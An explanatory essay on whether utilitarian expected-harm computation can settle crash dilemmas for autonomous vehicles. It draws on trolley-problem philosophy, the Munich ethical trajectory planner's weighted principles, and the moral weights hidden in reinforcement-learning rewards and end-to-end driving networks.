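# Whether utilitarian computation can settle ethical choices for autonomous vehicles

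## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least within stated conditions, without a human ready to correct it at each moment. Like any other vehicle, it will sometimes be about to hit something, and occasionally it will be able to steer but every path open to it would cause harm. Since about 2014, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued over what the software should do in those cases.

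Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger comes round a corner and its brakes fail. Five people are crossing the street ahead. The taxi can do three things:

- stay in its lane and kill the five,
- swerve right and kill one pedestrian on the pavement,
- swerve left into a wall and kill the passenger.

*Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a human driver in almost exactly this position. This is a dilemma case, a situation in which every available manoeuvre will, or probably will, seriously harm someone.

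One proposal, utilitarian computation, is that the car's software should estimate the expected harm of each manoeuvre and take the one with the lowest total. Expected harm is the severity of each possible injury multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone affected, with everyone's harm counted impartially. If every collision in the taxi case is certain to kill, staying in the lane causes five deaths, while hitting the pedestrian or the wall causes one, so those two options tie. If an airbag gives the passenger even a small chance of surviving, hitting the wall has the lowest expected harm, and the taxi does that.

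This apparent answer may come from the arithmetic, or from someone's earlier decision that a passenger's life and a pedestrian's should count the same.

### What the vehicle does

An autonomous vehicle repeats a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and often laser scanners measure the surroundings. Software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions, speeds and probable types (cyclist, lorry, traffic cone), and predicts where each may be over the next few seconds. A planner then generates possible paths, scores them and sends the best one to the steering, motor and brakes. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps. Either way, the vehicle acts on estimates and lacks the certainty assumed in the taxi story.

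The industry's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts avoiding crashes and reducing their severity as functions of any system at these levels.

The technical name for the "stated conditions" in the definition of an autonomous vehicle is the operational design domain. It covers the conditions for which engineers designed a particular system, which can include weather, geography, time of day and type of road, according to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) from the standards body BSI. In two examples from ASAM, another standards organisation, a motorway system might work only on a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather, while a slow shuttle might follow fixed urban routes among pedestrians and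 cyclists. Only a Level 5 system has an unlimited domain, under the specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

The domain matters to the ethics because it determines which dilemmas can arise. The motorway system will rarely encounter five people on a crossing, while the shuttle will do so daily, though usually at a speed where braking is enough to avoid hitting them. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, complains that reports celebrating self-driving advances often omit the domain, and coins the term "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that can drive itself in one environment can do so equally well in others.

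### Utilitarianism and deontology

Utilitarianism is the view that people should always promote overall well-being. Chappell and colleagues, in *Types of Utilitarianism*, break it into four claims. The value of outcomes is what ultimately matters morally. The value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. A given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it. These amounts add up, so helping five people by a given amount each is five times as good as helping one person by that amount.

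Critics most often attack the adding-up in cases like the taxi's. Some hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one death. Chappell and colleagues point out that most people nevertheless accept sums of this kind in road policy. Extremely low speed limits would save lives, but hardly anyone wants them, because they would inconvenience so many drivers.

Act utilitarianism applies the test to each action. In the taxi case, it compares the three manoeuvres available in that situation. Under rule utilitarianism, an action is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted or followed them. The two theories can favour different manoeuvres in the same crash. A rule that vehicles must never mount the pavement might do more good overall than a rule of minimising deaths in each crash, perhaps because people could then walk without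 watching the traffic. A rule utilitarian who believed that would forbid the swerve to the right even where it would save four lives on balance.

Utilitarians mostly advise against making decisions by utilitarian calculation. They treat the theory as a criterion of what makes an act right, and recommend ordinary rules of thumb for deciding what to do, because constant calculation invites error and can end in paralysis. Chappell and colleagues know of no one who has defended using the theory as both criterion and decision procedure. Paralysis is not much of a worry for a computer, but a computer working from bad estimates will still make errors, however fast it calculates. So even a convinced utilitarian could doubt that a car should run a utilitarian computation during a crash.

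Deontology is the main rival to utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontological theories judge a choice by whether it conforms to moral norms, and in their most familiar forms they hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The two deontological duties that matter most for crashes are the duty not to harm people, above all not to kill them, and the duty not to use people merely as means, which goes back to Immanuel Kant.

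"Using" someone has a narrow sense here. On one account in the encyclopedia entry *Treating Persons as Means*, an agent uses a person only if she does something to that person in pursuit of her own end and intends the person's presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child does not use the spectator, who was only in the way. By the same reasoning, a car that swerves to avoid five people and hits a sixth does not use the sixth, since the swerve would have saved the five even if the pavement had been empty. But a car that steered into a cyclist because the impact would slow it down would be using the cyclist.

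A third family of deontological theories, contractualism, ties right and wrong to principles that people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject. On this view, adding up the harms is not enough to justify an act to a person who would bear them.

### The trolley cases

Philosophers test these theories against each other with invented cases. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. Foot compared this with a judge facing a mob that will kill five hostages unless a culprit is found. The judge can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. Each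 case trades one life for five, yet almost everyone thinks the driver should steer towards the one workman and is appalled at the idea of the judge executing the innocent man.

A traditional explanation, the doctrine of double effect, is that the judge aims at a death while the driver only foresees one. Foot had once found the arguments for it conclusive but came to prefer an explanation based on two kinds of duty. Negative duties are duties not to harm people, for example by killing or robbing them, and positive duties are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge would be breaking a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, which he may not do.

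Lillehammer (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, describes Foot's tram example as an illustration of how a theory of duties could also handle a case where counting the dead seems appropriate. Foot did not regard the example as a puzzle, and Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, denies that it is strictly a moral dilemma.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) introduced the puzzle. In Thomson's version, the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, so on Foot's account the bystander may not throw the switch. Thomson thought it was permissible anyway. In another of her cases, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a footbridge into its path. Everyone she asked said this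 would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five.

Thomson's explanation at the time appealed to rights. The bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge does, whether or not he dies. She admitted that she was unsure why morality should exempt redirecting threats and nothing else. She also doubted that a ban on using people could explain the difference between the cases. If the side track looped back towards the five, so that only the one man's body would stop the trolley, the bystander would need him there just as a surgeon needs an organ donor. Thomson thought that turning the trolley would still be permissible.

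In 2008 Thomson withdrew her view that a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and onto one workman. Her argument, as Kamm reports it, first supposes that the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself to save them, he may not sacrifice someone else. The argument then returns to the case where he cannot sacrifice himself. If he would not have chosen to die, he may not sacrifice the workman, and if he would have, he still lacks the workman's consent. Thomson's argument therefore concludes that he must let the five die.

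Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, replies that this confuses a person's character with what the person may do. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives should still blacken a stranger's toenail rather than let the five die. The objection is a good one, and it shows at least that an agent's unwillingness to accept a harm to save others cannot by itself make it wrong to impose that harm on someone else.

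How far this applies to cars depends on which character in the stories a car resembles. In a 2025 book on self-driving dilemmas, which Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair compare a swerving car to the bystander. They replace the footbridge case with a "microcar" case, in which an empty vehicle with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians and the only way to stop it is to send a small autonomous car, with its passenger, into its path. They conclude that swerving is permissible and sacrificing the microcar is not. Hölzer answers that no explanation of this pair of judgments has convinced many philosophers. The alternative, according to Hölzer, is to give up redirecting vehicles altogether, which Hölzer says Thomson herself did.

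That goes further than Thomson did. She came to deny that a bystander may turn the trolley, but, as Shaver notes, she still held in her 2008 article that a driver who must kill either five people or one has to turn towards the one. In her example, a motorist whose brakes have failed kills the five even if he takes his hands off the wheel, so he cannot claim that he only let them die. The taxi looks much more like that motorist than like a passer-by, since nothing else is driving it. It is harder to say whether the engineers who wrote its rule a year earlier are also in the driver's position.

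Kamm argues that a driver who would otherwise kill five people may turn the trolley, but may not stop it by pressing a button that topples a man into its path or by setting off a bomb that also kills a bystander. If Kamm is right, Foot's rule of least injury is too permissive as it stands, and so is any program that chooses only by total harm.

### Three meanings of "settle"

To ask whether a computation can settle what the car ought to do is to ask one of three things.

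Settling an ethical choice may mean selecting an action. The software has to send some command to the steering, and a procedure settles the choice in this sense if it always produces one. Utilitarian computation does this except when the best options have equal total utility. However, a coin toss or a standing instruction to brake in a straight line would also settle the choice in this sense.

Settling an ethical choice may mean justifying the action to those harmed. The pedestrian on the pavement, or her family, would have to be given a reason that they could not reasonably reject. Thomson argued in 1985 that ranking the options is not enough for this. She imagined a surgeon whose carelessness has poisoned five patients, and who can save them only by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. If the surgeon spares the visitor, he will have killed five people, which is worse than killing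 one, but he must still spare him. Judgments about which acts are worse, she wrote, "do not by themselves settle the question" of what a person may do. She also suspected that the bystander who turns the trolley wrongs the man on the side track even if turning it is permissible, because that man never offered his life.

Settling a choice may also mean ending reasonable disagreement, so that informed people who have thought carefully about the case have no good ground for differing. A law or a large majority in a survey can stop the argument over what cars will do without achieving this. The trolley literature gives little reason for optimism. Thomson reversed her view of the bystander case after more than two decades, and Kamm and Shaver both resist the reversal. Even Foot's driver, the easy case, may be disputed, since Thomson thought the philosopher John Taurek might have told the driver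 to flip a coin.

The taxi's software must choose an action within a fraction of a second. There is no such deadline for justifying the choice or answering those who disagree with it, and the people who build and regulate the taxi can start this work years before it reaches the corner.

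## What a utilitarian computation needs before it can run

As a formula, the expected harm of a manoeuvre $m$, which a utilitarian computation minimises, is

$$E(m) = \sum_i \sum_k w_i \, s_k \, p_{ik}(m)$$

The index $i$ runs over the people whom the manoeuvre $m$ might hurt, and $k$ over the kinds of injury. The term $p_{ik}(m)$ is the probability that person $i$ suffers injury $k$ if the car carries out $m$. The term $s_k$ is the severity of that injury on a scale where death equals 1, and $w_i$ is the weight given to harm to that person. A strictly impartial computation sets every $w_i$ to 1.

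The sum is trivial for a computer, but somebody has to answer six questions before it can run:

- Which manoeuvres are on the list?
- How likely is each one to end in a collision?
- How badly would each collision injure the people in it?
- How many serious injuries are as bad as one death?
- Whose harm counts, and does everyone's count equally?
- What does the car do if two manoeuvres come out level?

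A utilitarian computation depends on moral choices about how to weigh injury against death, who counts, and how to break ties. Better sensors and more crash data cannot settle these choices, though they can improve the answers about manoeuvres, collisions and injuries.

### Estimating the facts

A car can only take a path that its planner has generated, so the list of manoeuvres can determine the outcome before any utilities are added up. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated an emergency at a T-junction 1,880 times, varying the car's speed, the time left before impact and the grip of the road. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions, and the mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. A planner that could only brake would sometimes face a dilemma where one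 that could also steer would go round the obstacle.

Choosing what goes on the list also involves ethical judgment, though. Designers who leave out every path that crosses the pavement have already partly decided how the car may treat pedestrians, whatever numbers they enter later.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich with a well-documented method for estimating the probabilities and injuries. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the planner in 2023. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user, with a two-dimensional bell curve around it to represent the uncertainty. The chance of a collision at a given moment is roughly the share of that curve inside the car's outline.

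The planner then estimates how violently a collision would change each party's speed. If road user A hits road user B, the change for A is B's share of their combined mass $M$, multiplied by the speed at which the two are moving relative to each other:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{M_B}{M_A + M_B}\,\lvert \mathbf{v}_A - \mathbf{v}_B \rvert$$

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The researchers fitted curves to American crash records to convert this change in speed into a probability of serious or worse injury (grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale). The curve is steeper for pedestrians and cyclists than for people inside vehicles.

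### Choosing the moral weights

Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But their measure records only the chance of an injury of grade 3 or above, so it gives a death the same weight as a serious injury from which the victim recovers.

Deciding who counts is also more complicated than it seems. The Munich planner leaves out property damage and animals. It also ignores age and sex, as German and European guidelines require. It cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle, so it gives each vehicle one risk value, whether it is a full minibus or a motorcycle. It also leaves out people it cannot detect, such as a child hidden behind a parked van. Some proposals would add a dial for passengers to adjust how much they themselves count.

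The formula does not settle ties, so they need a separate rule. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) imagines a car with four possible actions, which would certainly kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people. It assigns them costs of 0, 4, 0 and 2, the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum, which leaves two actions equally good. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, considered random choice and rejected it because the planner can identify a best path and taking another would be hard to justify. That reason does not apply when two paths are equally good. Exact ties will be rare with measured quantities, but a program that takes the first of the equal options on its list is still using a tie rule, perhaps without anyone having considered it.

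### Braking or swerving

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the moral weights. A car with one passenger can brake or swerve. Braking does not endanger the passenger, but the car still has an 80% chance of hitting two pedestrians, each of whom would then have a 10% risk of dying and a 30% risk of surviving with a serious injury. If the car swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 15% risk of dying and a 60% risk of surviving with a serious injury.

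Braking leads to 0.8 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.16 expected deaths and swerving to 0.15, so a car that counts only deaths swerves. But braking also leads to 0.8 × 2 × 0.30 = 0.48 expected serious injuries, and swerving to 0.60. If a serious injury is $s$ times as bad as a death, braking is better when

$$0.16 + 0.48s < 0.15 + 0.60s$$

which is true whenever $s$ is greater than one twelfth. Someone who thinks that ten serious injuries are as bad as one death should want the car to brake, and someone who thinks it takes twenty should want it to swerve.

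Two consequentialists could agree on every probability in a crash dilemma and still disagree about what the car should do. Roff (2018), however, writes in *The folly of trolleys* that a consequentialist has no real problem with these dilemmas, because the numbers determine the choice.

Other principles do not add up harm. Maximin, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, is the principle of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. One version minimises the highest risk of death that any individual faces. Each pedestrian's risk is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 if the car brakes, and the passenger's is 0.15 if it swerves, so the car brakes. An equality principle, which aims to keep people's risks close together, also favours braking here.

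| What the car minimises | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.16 | 0.15 | Swerve |
| Deaths plus injuries, 20 injuries to a death | 0.184 | 0.180 | Swerve |
| Deaths plus injuries, 10 injuries to a death | 0.208 | 0.210 | Brake |
| Deaths plus injuries, 1 injury to a death | 0.64 | 0.75 | Brake |
| Highest individual risk of death | 0.08 | 0.15 | Brake |
| Average gap between two people's risks of death | 0.053 | 0.10 | Brake |

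The road, the car and the injuries are the same in every row.

### How the Munich planner combines principles

The Munich planner samples many possible paths for the next two seconds and checks which are physically possible, free of collisions and within a limit on risk. It computes a penalty for each path in the best available class, follows the path with the lowest penalty, and starts again a tenth of a second later. In normal driving, the penalty includes comfort and progress as well as risk, but if no acceptable path remains, it includes only risk.

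The planner therefore distributes risk all the time, for instance when it sets its distance from a cyclist, and has no separate mode for dilemmas. The Bavarian research institute bidt makes the same point about following distances and braking, and adds that a rule shared by many cars has far wider effects than one driver's habits.

Five principles enter the calculation:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk across all road users. This is the utilitarian part.
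- The equality principle minimises the average gap between the risks of any two road users.
- The maximin principle minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. (The version in the braking example took probability into account.)
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risks of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100%.
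- The maximum acceptable risk excludes any path above a set limit, unless every path exceeds it.

The planner multiplies the Bayes, equality and maximin costs by weights, adds them up and subtracts the responsibility discount.

Geisslinger defends the mixture by arguing that each main principle leads to bad choices on its own. The equality principle would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one, because the two people would face equal risks. The Bayes principle would choose a 50% chance of maximal harm to one person over a 50% chance of harm rated 0.6 out of 1 to each of two people. The case against maximin is less convincing. Maximin would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50% chance of maximal harm to each, and quite a few people might agree with that choice, since the total risk is only slightly higher (1.1 against 1.0).

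According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. The algorithm still produces an answer when principles conflict, because it computes a weighted sum, but the weights determine that answer in the hard cases.

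Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally in their published tests, as an example, and wrote that the actual weights should come from a social consensus. In the 2024 dissertation, Geisslinger used average weights from an online survey: 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) pairs a decision model for hazardous situations with a list of value-laden terms that still need technical specification.

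Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and added up the estimated harm from the crashes. The "mixed" version used the survey weights, the "selfish" one minimised only the risk to the autonomous vehicle, and the baseline had no term for risk.

| Version | Autonomous vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
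| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from considering risk at all. In this comparison, the choice of principle affected who was harmed more than how much harm occurred. The selfish planner caused only about 2% more total harm than the mixed one, but more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

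The equality principle protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it caused about a third more total harm than the Bayes principle. Maximin caused almost as much total harm as ignoring risk. It also harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did, though it might seem designed to protect them. This is probably because maximin disregards probability, so the car may steer into a likely crash to avoid an unlikely catastrophe.

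These totals are not forecasts for real streets, because many of the scenarios were deliberately dangerous and the other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car. Since the car alone had to avoid every collision, Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle.

Limiting acceptable risk to 0.00001 (probability times harm) reduced the mixed planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73, and Geisslinger attributes the increase to traffic that would not slow down for a hesitant car. In a separate demonstration on a country road with oncoming trucks, the same software overtook a slow scooter only when it had no risk limit.

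### What later planners changed

Some later work improves the estimates without changing the ethics. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner and optimises the network that predicts where other road users will go.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) changed the method of choosing to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. They kept the Munich harm formula and the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, dropped responsibility, and required the software to keep its accumulated ethical cost below a limit. On 75 recorded traffic scenarios that it had not trained on, the strictest version imposed an average risk of 0.071 on others, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for one without any risk cost.

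With the strictest limit, the ethical version also exposed its own car to less risk than the selfish version did (0.029 against 0.041). With the loosest limit, it exposed its own car to more. The results varied so much between scenarios that the gap between these two versions is weak evidence, though the gap between them and the version without a risk cost is large.

The points contain moral weights. In Li and Okhrin's scheme, the car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Any of these events ends the run, so the car cannot make up for a collision by arriving afterwards. But hitting a pedestrian still counts as one and a half times as bad as hitting a vehicle, and exactly as bad as driving off the road. The ethical cost, by contrast, treats all road users equally.

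Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may compute a low risk based on its own plan, while the other driver does not know it is there. Their own planner therefore also estimates how predictable the car is to other road users. The Munich planner has no term for what other people can see, but Tolksdorf and colleagues overstate their case when they write that it accounts for no asymmetry between road users. Its harm formula distinguishes heavy road users from light ones and protected from unprotected ones.

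In 683 simulated scenarios, the new planner minimised the average of the risk from the car's perspective and the risk from other road users' perspective. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, it raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk from the others' perspective gave the worst overall result. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models of what drivers predict about an autonomous vehicle are still at an early stage. They also chose to weight the two perspectives equally.

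*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead ranks rules by priority. Any path that does better than an optimal path under one rule must do worse under another rule that is not lower in priority. This removes the need for an exchange rate between rules of different rank, but the ranking is also a moral input, and it lets any gain under a higher-priority rule outweigh any loss under a lower one. If the designers ranked deaths above injuries, the car in the braking example would swerve to avoid 0.01 expected deaths, however many additional injuries that caused.

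### Whether the estimates are good enough

The example supplied exact probabilities, which no car has. Roff argues that trolley cases misdescribe driving for this reason. The person at the switch knows what each option will do and chooses once, whereas a car makes a series of decisions, each based on overlapping probability distributions. According to this objection, ranking options by a difference between 0.16 and 0.15 is meaningless if the estimates are rough enough.

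One reply is that expected values are meant to deal with uncertainty. Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by harm because nobody knows in advance whether a collision will happen. Uncertainty about the probability itself need not matter either. If engineers think the chance of hitting the pedestrians is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the expected number of deaths is still 0.16. And a car that always brakes in its lane, without calculating, exposes the pedestrians to the same danger.

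This reply works only if the errors cancel out, and Geisslinger acknowledges several possible sources of error that lean one way. The planner accounts for uncertainty about where others will go, but not about whether the sensors have detected and located them correctly. Its bell curves also spread into places where a road user cannot be, such as beyond the edge of the road, so it underestimates the chance of a collision. In the braking example, that error would affect the moving pedestrians but not the wall, which would bias the planner towards braking into the pedestrians.

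The method of estimation can matter even more. Suppose the software's best guess puts a cyclist exactly where the car will be in two seconds, but the guess could easily be off by five metres (one standard deviation) in each direction. The Munich measure is roughly the share of the bell curve that falls inside the car's outline, which is about 5% for an ordinary car. Li and Okhrin's formula gives 100%, because it depends on the car's distance from the centre of the curve relative to the curve's width, and here that distance is zero. If the two average paths do not overlap, the same formula gives 0%, even for a near miss. The 5% and 100% figures are both called collision probabilities, but they would affect a utilitarian computation very differently.

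More data will help only slowly, because dangerous moments are rare. Li and Okhrin found that the computed risk was close to zero most of the time, so they had to make their software revisit the few risky moments more often in training. Frequent replanning also helps, because a car that recalculates every tenth of a second can start to brake, then swerve if the next estimate is worse. But at 50 km/h it travels about 1.4 metres between calculations, and it soon has no other options left.

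How accurate the estimates must be depends partly on the moral weights. If only deaths count, the car in the example should swerve when the chance of hitting the pedestrians is above 0.75 and brake when it is below. The estimate is 0.8, so a small error could reverse the choice. If a serious injury counts as much as a death, the threshold rises to about 0.94, and the same error would not change the choice.

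A cautious designer might program the car to brake in its lane unless swerving is better by a clear margin. That would stop it from swerving into a wall over a difference of 0.01. It would also shift risk from the passenger to whoever is in the road ahead, and the designer would have to decide how large the margin should be.

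## Whether the car decides or carries out its designers' choice

A designer sets such a margin perhaps years before anyone is in danger. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which teachers asked mathematics students what a self-driving car should optimise for in a potential collision. The teachers suggested the total number of lives, the lives of the people in the car, or the total insurance payout. A computer could work with any of these. Several philosophers conclude that whoever picks the objective makes the moral choice, and that the car only carries it out.

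The argument has three premises:

1. The car's program, its objective and its inputs fix what it does in a crash.
2. People chose the program and the objective beforehand.
3. Choosing a rule that ranks outcomes is making the moral choice.

If these are all true, a utilitarian computation only carries out a choice that designers, companies or regulators made before the crash about how the vehicle ranks its options.

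*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) retells a case Kamm imagined in 1996, in which someone has to program a driverless ambulance. It will either always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never do so. If the ambulance later runs someone over, it would be odd to ask why the ambulance decided to, because whoever programmed it made that choice.

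Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that it is misleading to speak of machines making split-second decisions about life and death, because people make the morally most important decisions at the planning stage and the car's "decisions" implement them. The philosopher John Harris says more bluntly that such vehicles do only "programmed selecting between alternatives". According to Nyholm, Harris also objects to letting machines judge who lives and who dies. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a car that only selects as programmed judges nobody. Harris's objection then applies to the people who wrote the selection rule.

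Some researchers describe these systems differently. *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* predicts that each vehicle will make thousands of decisions affecting human welfare on every trip, though it warns against confusing them with human decisions. It also quotes Johnson and Verdicchio's (2017) definition of AI research as designing artefacts that can reach a goal without a programmer fully specifying what they do. If driving software fits that definition, it is less clear that people chose what the car does.

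### Driving software that nobody wrote

The argument fits the Munich planner well because the planner's engineers wrote down a harm formula, and anyone who knows its weights can trace why the car took one path over another.

Commercial vehicles, however, increasingly rely on trained neural networks. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), explained that its cars run on a single large network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next driving action. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the model controlling Waymo's commercial fleet was also trained "end to end", meaning that training adjusts every stage from sensors to driving plan together. According to Fortune (2025), the British company Wayve feeds raw sensor data into a neural network so that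 its cars can handle situations that written rules might not cover.

A car on a two-way road can drive through a deep puddle or move into the oncoming lane to avoid it. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, called this a "tiny trolley problem". A rule against puddles and another against oncoming lanes would not solve it, because the right choice depends on how far the car can see and whether anything is coming. Tesla stopped building its software from separate modules partly because its engineers found human values so hard to write in code.

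Some of the learned behaviour matters for safety. In a June talk under the same title, Elluswamy (2026) showed an empty Tesla robotaxi approaching a group of cyclists who suddenly fell into its path. The car swerved around them and returned to its lane. No engineer had written a rule for falling cyclists. Elluswamy said such behaviour emerges from training one large model on a lot of data.

This does not refute the claim that the car's program fixes what it does. By the time of a crash, the network is a long list of numbers, and the same numbers applied to the same sensor data will give the same command, barring a hardware fault or deliberate randomness. But for the claim to hold, "program" must include these learned numbers, which nobody chose. If the word means only what the engineers wrote, people chose the program, but it does not fix what the car does. The argument is valid only if "program"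 means the same thing in both premises.

Defenders of the view that the car carries out its designers' choice can revise it to say that people chose the process that produced the numbers the car uses to rank outcomes. How well this works depends on how much that process determines the ranking.

### What the designers still fix

Designers still set an objective. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains its driving software in a simulator by reinforcement learning, using rewards and penalties. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company tunes the Critic to catch problems ranging from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. When asked in February whether Tesla gives rewards or penalties for collisions in its simulator, Elluswamy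 said it does.

Neither Waymo's accounts nor Elluswamy's talks give the size of these penalties, but research papers often publish theirs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the reward is usually a weighted sum of things like safety, efficiency and comfort. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a penalty of 1.5 for a collision, a weight of 0.9 for progress and a weight of 0.15 for comfort. A single collision penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a parked lorry, unless some other term separates them. Li and Okhrin set a higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Both approaches use moral weights set by a person.

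*Driving is a Game* reports that changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance in a test set of hard traffic scenes, while removing a whole term made performance noticeably worse. But an average score over many scenes mainly measures how well the car gets through traffic. The exact weights could still matter in a scene where somebody has to be hit, because two cars with different weights could have almost the same average score and yet hit different people.

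Designers can also have the software learn the reward from expert drivers. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) warns that rewards learned this way are hard to explain and may produce unexpected behaviour. Even when a system is trained on people's moral feedback, like the one in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), somebody first decides which moral theories to teach it.

Tesla's engineers also choose the data. The fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, more than the company could store, so they write triggers that pick out the rare and interesting moments. Tesla also has to decide which driving is worth copying, since some human drivers, as Elluswamy said in the June talk, "do horrible things for no good reason". That decision is partly a moral one. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy wrote that robots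 trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value", but this claim overlooks the need to choose which human driving to copy.

Still, when a car learns from human driving, other people also influence the choice. The moral weight that a Tesla gives to a dog in the road may come partly from thousands of drivers who braked for dogs without knowing they were teaching a car. The prior-choice argument is usually about a few designers who, unlike these drivers, know what they are choosing.

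Dilemma cases are rare even in a very large driving dataset, so a learned system will mostly have to extrapolate to them from ordinary traffic. Networks can extrapolate surprisingly well. Elluswamy said that Tesla first released its software in China without any Chinese training data, and that the software coped with narrow mountain roads. But a network that extrapolates to a choice between two pedestrians will do so from examples that nobody selected with that choice in mind.

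Waymo's engineers add limits that the driving model cannot override. The company says it prefers to let "data, rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant, but it also runs a separate onboard system that checks every path the model proposes against physical constraints and traffic law. This system blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, explains this kind of caution by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot be reloaded like a web page.

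In a dilemma case, however, every path risks a collision. The engineers must either have decided what the car does when no path passes the check or left it to a default. Waymo does not say which in either of its two accounts.

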